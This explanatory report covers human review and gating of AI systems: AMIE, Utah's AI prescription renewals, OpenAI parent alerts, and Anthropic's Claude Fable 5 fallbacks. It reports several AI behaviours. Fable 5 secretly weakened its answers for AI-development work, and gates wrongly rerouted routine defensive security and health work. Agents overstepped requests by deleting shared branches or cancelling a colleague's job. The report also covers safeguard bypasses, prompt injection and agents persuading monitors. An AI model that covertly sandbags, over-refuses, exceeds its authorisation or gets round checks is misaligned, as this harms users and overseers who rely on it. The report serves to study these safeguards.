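Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of AMIE's cases and made it worse in 21.7%. The deferral rule would predict this if AMIE was already the better diagnostician on these cases, since the reviewers had the same transcript and couldn't question the patient. Review still helped in other ways. Physicians consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and they often added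 tests or called for more urgent care. Some of the apparent harm may also reflect differences in taste, because many edits just shortened AMIE's long notes.

The study can't establish that AMIE is better than ordinary care. The clinicians, especially the physicians, weren't used to taking a history without giving advice, and nobody trained them for it. Actors also work from a prepared case with a known answer, whereas real patients may forget symptoms or describe them badly, as people did in the Oxford trial. The 60 scenarios don't represent the mix of patients in a clinic.

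The ban on individual advice is also hard to define. Three raters who checked dialogues from an earlier version of AMIE agreed on only 80% of turns. In the new study, one borderline reply suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. A simple pass rate also understates how much raters disagreed with some human judgments. Independent evaluators considered the editing of the patient's message inappropriate in 43.3% of cases.

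### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a system that would eventually make many decisions without a doctor's prior approval. On January 6, 2026, the state entered an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI checks for new warning signs and drug interactions. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, if it detects a problem or is uncertain, refers the patient to a clinician (Medical Economics, 2026).

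The rules for Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals exclude the riskiest decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from writing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled or addictive drugs. Fortune (2026) reports that the pilot covers 190 common medications and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number at 192, all for chronic conditions.

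Fortune and Medical Economics report that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug category before the AI can act alone there. After that, Doctronic will check a random 10%. According to Healthesystems, however, the contract has doctors approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, check every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000, and then move to monthly reviews.

If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, that would rule out frequent serious errors but not rare ones. The true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the AI made a serious error in one of every 500 renewals on average, doctors would have about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Random checks would eventually find such errors, but a check after the pharmacy has dispensed the drug may come too late for the patient.

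The pilot soon met opposition. In an April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and urged the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. In July, the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026) reported that Utah had waived the state rules that would have blocked the pilot and that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

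The published results are encouraging, but they come from the phase in which a doctor must approve every AI decision. After about three months, the Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, an outside test found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

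In later data reported by TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing clinicians agreed with most of its recommendations. If those shares held once the AI could act alone, and doctors checked a tenth of its renewals, they would still review about 35 of every 100 requests, though that is much less work than reviewing them all.

Agreement with doctors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, though the state has begun an independent review. If those physicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some may have gone along with it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Having doctors decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation would be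 a good check.

The doctors also need information that the AI lacks, or they will miss the same things. A renewal may look routine to a reviewer who doesn't know that another clinic recently found kidney damage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which could help both the AI and the reviewing doctor.

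### Fifty-two shifts a day

Human review is much harder to organise for a large chatbot. The gate in the earlier example flagged about 5,000 of 10 million exchanges. If that were one day's traffic and each flag took five minutes to review, the work would take

5,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 417 hours

If a company sends 5,000 exchanges a day to human reviewers and each takes five minutes to review, the work fills about 52 eight-hour shifts every day. If reviewers worked five days a week, the company would need about 73 of them, before allowing for holidays or illness. With only 50 on duty each day, they would review 4,800 exchanges and the backlog would grow by 200 a day. After 24 days, a new query would wait a full day for a decision.

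Low precision makes the work monotonous as well as expensive. In an eight-hour shift, each reviewer would read 96 exchanges, about two of them harmful. A reviewer who cleared every exchange without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so a manager who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice. Pressure to work faster wouldn't help either, since the rare harmful exchange may need the closest reading.

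Reviewers who miss harmful exchanges can make a gate worse. Suppose they mistakenly release 20% of the harmful exchanges the gate caught but correctly release 99% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the result depends on the stakes:

| | Harmful exchanges answered | Harmless exchanges stopped | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
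| Gate alone | 5 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Gate and reviewer | 24 | 50 | 2,450 | 24,050 |

Even ignoring wages, letting reviewers release queries helps only if a miss is less than about 260 times as bad as a needless refusal. That could well be true of election questions but not of weapons questions. Requiring two reviewers to agree before releasing anything would cut the last total to about 8,900 if their mistakes were independent. But a well-disguised request would probably fool both, and the workload would double.

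Research on AMIE offers some evidence that physicians reviewing its work pay attention and don't approve everything automatically. They judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically important edits. But they didn't know which cases came from an AI, so the study couldn't measure automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Vedadi and colleagues also found that AMIE's longer notes took more time to review than the clinicians'. They cite earlier research suggesting that over-reliance depends on how the system explains its advice, whether its confidence scores are accurate, and how people learn to use it.

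A developer can measure how often reviewers miss harmful exchanges by mixing known examples into the queue. If reviewers release a fifth of these, they are probably releasing a similar share of real harmful exchanges that resemble them. Known harmless exchanges are useful too, because they help detect reviewers who uphold every stop to avoid missing anything.

When there are too few reviewers, they should get the cases where review most reduces the expected loss. A gate can stop an obvious weapons request without a reviewer, so the highest-scoring cases aren't necessarily the ones to send. Under the earlier assumptions, ten reviewers could handle 960 cases a day. Their time would be better spent on borderline queries from users who can explain what they are doing, such as a researcher appealing a block, than on anonymous messages that give them nothing more to check.

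### Alerting a parent

In an emergency, the most dangerous part of handing a query to a person can be the wait. OpenAI's alerts to parents, introduced in September 2025, show how hard it is to be both fast and careful. The alerts require parents and teenagers to link their accounts. If the system detects possible self-harm, OpenAI says, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case and contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably arrive hours after a flagged conversation. OpenAI might also contact the police if a child was in danger and it couldn't reach the parents.

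An alert can bring in someone who knows the teenager and can be physically present, which no chatbot can do. But alerts can also do harm. A student writing a story about suicide could set off a mistaken alert and face a frightened parent, and a teenager whose parents are the cause of the distress could be made less safe. Some teenagers may stop confiding in ChatGPT, or use an account their parents don't know about.

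OpenAI limits the loss of privacy by not giving parents access to conversations by default. OpenAI (2025) says that even in a suspected emergency it shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. But reviewers still have to read what the teenager wrote, and the alert itself reveals something very personal. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI expects some false alarms and prefers them to missing a case. Parents can opt out of the alerts.

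Suppose the system flags 200 teenagers, of whom 20 are in acute danger. Alerting every parent immediately would reach all 20 families but alarm 180 others needlessly. If reviewers checked the flags first, removing 90% of the false alarms but missing 10% of the real emergencies, 18 families would be alarmed needlessly. Two of the 20 families in an emergency would hear nothing, and the other 18 would hear later. Whether that is better depends heavily on how long the review takes.

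Outside tests suggest that the alerts often fail to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Common Sense Media, October 2026) reports on tests of OpenAI's new version for teenagers. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

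OpenAI disputed the findings. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, quotes a spokesperson who said that alerts can take hours to start working after families link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had received a timely alert. The tests can't show whether the classifier missed the conversations, the reviewers decided against an alert, or the feature wasn't yet active. But a delay of several hours is a serious weakness for a parent who has just linked an account because of an immediate worry.

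The count of two in 450 also isn't a miss rate, because many prompts may have belonged to the same conversation and some may not have called for an alert. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to know which conversations called for an alert and what happened in each. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *what we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other missing figures, including how many families have linked their accounts and how long alerts take to reach parents.

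Meta plans to alert parents if a teen's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, July 2026). OpenAI has planned a feature that lets adults choose in advance who should be notified if they may need support. This gives users more control over their privacy, and someone with an abusive relative can pick a friend instead.

While the reviewers are still deciding, the chatbot can also encourage a teenager to call a crisis line or find a trusted adult nearby. This doesn't require anyone's approval and does little harm if the teenager turns out not to be in danger. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Improving those replies could help even teenagers who have never linked their accounts to a parent's.

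## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was gated?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 behind an unusually broad gate and spent the next five months narrowing it. The figures it published during that time show roughly who lost answers and how much each change helped them, but it is harder to establish how much protection the gate gave.

### The launch

Fable 5 was the first of Anthropic's "Mythos-class" models that anyone could use. An earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, had gone only to selected organisations. Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day as Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model but had fewer cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted defenders, while Fable 5 went to everyone else with the gate in place.

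The gate covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detected one of these subjects, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic's earlier biology gates had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become good at practical scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It beat specialised models without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could build a narrower classifier.

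The safeguards did well in early tests. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tasks when nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

The Hacker News (2026) points out that the 5% figure counts every fallback, including justified ones. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions that the gate wrongly interrupted. It is also an average over all users, so a security analyst's rate could be many times higher.

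### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of restriction in a 319-page system card. Fable 5 would weaken its own answers, without notifying users, when it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

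One argument for hiding such a limit is that people trying to get around the gate can tell when a visible block has stopped them, and can reword the request until it works. Anthropic defended the restriction by saying that it avoided accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

But a deliberately weak answer can do more harm than a refusal. An engineer who gets subtly poor training code may run it, spend a week on the results and conclude that the idea was bad, whereas a refusal would have led them to look for help elsewhere. The harm also extends beyond the 0.03%, because anyone working on AI who got a disappointing answer from Fable 5 had to wonder whether the answer was deliberately weak.

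Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said losing access to leading models in such an underhand way was "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs hype safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

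The reversal changed only how Anthropic would enforce the restriction. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI had objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, and a visible block has the same effect. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that trigger a fallback.

### Nineteen days offline

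On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models, requiring Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This is an extreme case of a rule that depends on who the user is when the gate's only input is the user's text.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an interest in playing down Amazon's finding, but it also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

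The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. In more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the method Amazon had reported, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Outside tests by Mercor, which benchmarks models on professional work, showed this loss. After Fable 5 returned with a stricter gate, it solved 54.8% of Mercor's software engineering tasks, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost about half of its lead over Opus. Fable 5's results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged.

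### The safety margin

Anthropic also said it had knowingly blocked harmless requests to create a safety margin. A classifier makes mistakes near the boundary between safe and harmful requests, and lets through some harmful ones that look slightly safer than they are. Anthropic therefore moves the boundary some way into the safe side, so that the classifier blocks more of these.

Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users but accepted it so that it could release the model's other capabilities widely.

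The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifier, because a minor bypass usually reaches only requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic said every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, was of this kind.

The government evidently took Amazon's finding more seriously, and there was no common standard for settling the question. Anthropic has since published a draft standard, on which it is working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a bypass on four things:

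- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The rating can therefore change over time. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to reveal it just before then could have been serious. Today the same bypass would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

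### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
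| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow |

Defenders regularly use some of the techniques on the prohibited list, but Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more. With high-risk dual use, the difference between a penetration tester and a criminal is whether the system's owner has given permission, which a classifier can't check.

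The line between high-risk and low-risk flaws depends on other companies' models. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find is high-risk, and it becomes low-risk once widely available models can find it too. This rule is sensible but hard to automate, because a classifier can't determine from a request to check code how well hidden the flaws are. Anthropic also has to revisit the rule whenever a competitor releases a better model.

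Around the launch, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to the weaker model. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign uses, so by its own standard most of this work was probably rerouted by mistake.

SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who found that terms central to defensive work often triggered a fallback. One was "CVE", the label for entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. A classifier that reacts to a profession's vocabulary will mostly stop members of that profession, because they use it routinely. The practitioner also mistook Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions for Fable 5's false positive rate.

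### What a blocked user sees and pays

After a fallback, a user can return to Fable 5, but the text that triggered the gate is still in the conversation and may trigger it again. That text may be in an attached file. Anthropic advises editing the earlier message before returning.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a question than switch models partway through a project. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to set up a fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets only a refusal.

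Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. If a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development stops a request before the model writes anything, Anthropic still charges for it. It doesn't charge for equally early blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity. When a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model had written. Anthropic also charges for the fallback's answer.

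Anthropic says the early charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies to the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch. If the charge covers the input, an attacker who tried 10,000 wordings of a 1,000-token request would pay about $100, which is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. The charge matters more for requests that include long documents. At 100,000 tokens each, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000, and a biologist whose paper triggered the gate by mistake would lose $1.

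### Thirty days of records

At launch, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers, after which it deletes the data in almost all cases. It said it needed the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, and it logs every time a person looks at it.

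Business customers objected, and with Fable 5.1 in September Anthropic offered an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the data on their own cloud systems, where Anthropic's automated checks still run, and their own staff do any human review by default. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. Anthropic still keeps other users' data for 30 days by default.

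The new arrangement protects privacy better, but it may leave Anthropic with less evidence about its own mistakes. When a bank's reviewers find that the gate stopped a harmless request, Anthropic may not find out unless the bank reports it.

### Rewriting the biology rules

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology gate. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer more everyday health questions and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

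The newer fallback was probably an improvement for those users. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic considered Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Fable 5 and let it answer such questions. Opus 5 had its own cybersecurity gate, which sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. This helps explain why Fable 5's cybersecurity fallback remained Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also reported how much total fallbacks fell on each product, so we can estimate what share had been about biology. On Claude.ai, the ordinary chatbot, total fallbacks fell by 67%. If the 85% cut in biology fallbacks was the only change, biology had made up about 79% of Claude.ai's fallbacks before the cut (0.67 / 0.85).

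| Product | Fall in total fallbacks | Estimated share that had been about biology | Estimated biology share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork (for office tasks) | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code (for programming) | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

These estimates assume that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product, though the true cut may have varied. If it was 95% on Claude.ai, biology's earlier share of fallbacks there was about 71%. That share was at least 67% unless other fallbacks fell too, because removing every biology fallback would have cut the total only by biology's share.

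The gate affected different people on different products. On Claude.ai, it mostly stopped biology questions, many of them probably about people's own health. In Claude Code and on the developer platform, most fallbacks had other causes, and cybersecurity was very likely the main one. The August change removed two-thirds of the fallbacks on Claude.ai but only 7% of those on the developer platform.

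Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no recall figure. A gate can cut fallbacks by 85% either by recognising harmless questions better or by letting more questions of every kind through. The detailed work on the rules suggests better recognition, but an outsider can't confirm that from the number of fallbacks.

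### Why 5% and 0.05% are hard to compare

A fallback rate of just under 5% of sessions looks a hundred times worse than the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in their trial the previous December. But a session can contain many exchanges, and one flag is enough for the whole session to count. If each exchange independently has a probability *r* of triggering the gate, the share of sessions with at least one fallback is

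1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

where *n* is the number of exchanges in a session. If sessions have 20 exchanges, a 5% session rate means that *r* is about 0.26%, or five times the rate in the trial. If they have 100, *r* is about 0.05%, the same as in the trial. The formula is only a rough guide, because flags cluster. Someone who asks one question about viruses often asks another.

The two gates also enforced very different rules. The trial covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's gate covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. Even a perfect classifier would stop far more traffic under the broader rules, so the higher figure isn't evidence that Fable 5's classifiers were less accurate.

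### What outside testers found

Companies that compare models had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 handed to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly science questions, and Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included such answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

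All of these results are compatible with fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, because a general index probably contains more hard science than ordinary conversations do, and Vals AI's near-total figure covers only gated subjects. The Vals AI figure was the useful one for a biologist deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 at launch.

Scores that include fallback answers measure what a customer gets, while scores that count refusals as failures measure how much of the work Fable 5 will do itself. Neither isolates the gate's effect on quality. The best way to estimate that is to compare Fable with Mythos, which is the same model behind a different gate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable's stricter gate seems to have lowered its score by about five points, though part of the gap could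 be chance.

### Would it have been better to wait?

Anthropic replied to the complaints that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The narrower classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. If Anthropic had waited for it, people who never ask about biology would have gone without Fable 5 for those 59 days, instead of only the 19 days when it was offline.

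The reply is also fairly persuasive for biologists if we compare their position with what it was before the launch. On June 8, Opus 4.8 was the best model Anthropic offered to the general public, so a biologist whose question fell back to it on June 10 missed an improvement but still got the same quality of answer as two days earlier.

Some customers, however, wanted to use a competitor's model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

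Anthropic's reply also leaves out some options. Anthropic could have opened verified access for biologists at launch, as it did for selected cybersecurity organisations, but it enrolled the first participants only in August. Vetting people for work on dangerous pathogens may take that long. The need for an early release can't justify the hidden limit on AI development, since Anthropic changed that policy within a day.

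### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September. Anthropic said programmers using Claude Code would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Permitting a task reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

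Anthropic measured the drop from Fable 5's previous safeguards, probably the stricter ones introduced in July, so the figure may overstate the improvement since June. If those safeguards had doubled the number of interventions, a 60% cut would leave programmers with only 20% fewer than in June. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic does say that false positives were lower than at Fable 5's launch. It kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and the gate was still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5.

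Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

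After the August and November cuts, biology blocks may now be about 91% below their level before the August rewrite (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 of that level), assuming people's questions stayed much the same. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but this is hard to check from the number of blocks.

Each block now means a greater loss in answer quality for the user, so fewer blocks don't necessarily mean a smaller total loss. Fable has improved quickly, while its fallbacks are still Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0%, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The gap between Fable and Opus 5 therefore grew from about 24 points to 46. If the value of an answer followed these scores, the remaining biology blocks would lose slightly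 more in total than all of Fable 5.1's did, despite being 40% fewer. This is only an illustration, because the test isn't specific to biology, but it suggests that a company should upgrade its fallbacks as well as narrow its gate, provided the newer fallback is still safe.

### Who gets the looser gate

Most professional biology and offensive security work still triggers a fallback on Fable 5.2. People who need help with this work can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, through one of two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded.

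The Cyber Verification Program is the older of the two. At first it reduced safeguards only on certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos went to the partners in Project Glasswing, a separate scheme for organisations that protect critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme has had three levels since October 6, all of which include a Mythos model. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) lists them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and says that Project Glasswing is now part of the programme.

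As with OpenAI's similar levels, the checks supply information that the text of a request lacks. When Anthropic described high-risk dual use in July, it said it would block penetration testing until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. The new programme is an attempt to provide such ways.

Biologists waited longer. In late August, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government. The programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology safeguards for professional research but not the other safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 under either programme, so a vaccine laboratory in Kenya, for example, could not get the same help however good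 its credentials. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners.

Anthropic also offers Mythos to some customers it hasn't verified, but restricts what they can use it for. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec notes that Claude Enterprise customers can use it even if they aren't in the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic decides in advance what the model will do with the code, so there is little need to guess a user's purpose from a message. This reduces the risk of misuse, but an attacker could still upload someone else's code and use the list of flaws.

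## How do gates change when the model acts on its own?

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task. It can read files, run code, send messages and sometimes spend money. The subject of a request predicts risk less well for an agent than for a chatbot, because one task can include steps with very different stakes. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder could delete the only copy of a company's accounts, even though the request isn't in a gated domain.

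The stakes of each step depend on what the action does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the user authorised it. Developers, mostly those who make programming tools, have therefore built gates that check actions. Gates on subjects such as biology still run alongside them.

### Fixing a payment bug

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the bug and refund them. The table compares a gate on the subject of cybersecurity, like the one on Fable 5, with a gate on actions.

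| Step | Gate by subject | Gate by action |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payment code | Might stop it, because the code deals with passwords and encryption | Runs automatically |
| Edit a copy and test it | Might stop it, for the same reason | Runs automatically |
| Upload customer records to a public debugging site | Probably lets it through | Blocks it |
| Deploy the fix to the live shop | Probably lets it through | Waits for the engineer's approval |
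| Refund $40 to a customer | Lets it through | Runs automatically |
| Refund $4,000 to a customer | Lets it through | Sends it to a person |

The subject gate is most likely to stop the two safest steps. Fable 5's classifiers check files as well as messages, so an old comment about a past attack could trigger them even if the engineer has never read it. A gate on the subject of payments would treat all six steps alike, so either the engineer would have to approve every file the agent opened or the agent could send money unchecked.

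The action gate lets the agent edit a copy because anyone can throw the copy away. Deployment is harder to undo because, even if the engineer restores the old version in minutes, customers may already have paid the wrong amount.

The shop can set the refund limit by comparing the cost of a check with the money it saves. Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, a person would catch 80% of those, and each check costs $4 of that person's time. Checking a refund of *x* dollars then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × *x* dollars, which is more than $4 when the refund is above $500. If the shop could recover half of each mistaken refund, the limit would rise to $1,000.

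The stakes of a command also depend on the circumstances. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a command that resets a project to an earlier state. It does little harm if the engineer has saved everything, but it could destroy a day's unsaved work. Anthropic's gate therefore checks for unsaved changes before evaluating the command. It also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. A topic classifier that read only the command would give it the same score regardless of these circumstances.

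### What did the user authorise?

An instruction to "fix the double charge" clearly permits the agent to edit the payment code, but it is less clear whether it permits refunds, even though refunds would help the customers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deliberately conservative rule under which whatever the agent chooses to do on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, asking "can we fix this?" doesn't permit the agent to change anything.

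Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents overstepped. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a project), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Both agents were trying to help, and neither request was about a dangerous subject.

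Instructions can also come from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A customer's complaint about the double charge, for instance, might include an instruction to send $4,000 to another account.

Anthropic's action classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in a complaint can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own explanations, because the agent might use them to persuade the classifier that the user had already approved a step. Without this material, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. A separate probe scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected injections.

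### How small error rates add up

Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges in their trial in December 2025, or one in 2,000. A chatbot user might never notice such a gate. But if an agent goes through 200 exchanges in one task, the chance that the gate interrupts it at least once is

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 9.5%

This assumes that flags are independent. In practice, they tend to cluster in fewer tasks. A flag rate of 0.05% gives an average of 0.1 flags per task. If every affected task had five flags, the gate would interrupt only 2% of tasks. It could interrupt at most 10%, which would happen if no task had more than one flag.

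The flag rate also varies between users. An engineer whose work resembles a gated subject might have a flag rate of 1% per exchange, so the gate would interrupt about 87% of their 200-exchange tasks. For a user with a rate of 0.001%, it would interrupt about 0.2% of them.

One flag can affect many exchanges, because a flagged conversation stays on the fallback model until someone switches it back, and nobody is there to do that during an overnight task. If each task starts on Fable and nobody switches back, independent flags at a rate of 0.05% would send about 5% of all exchanges to the weaker model, nearly a hundred times the flag rate.

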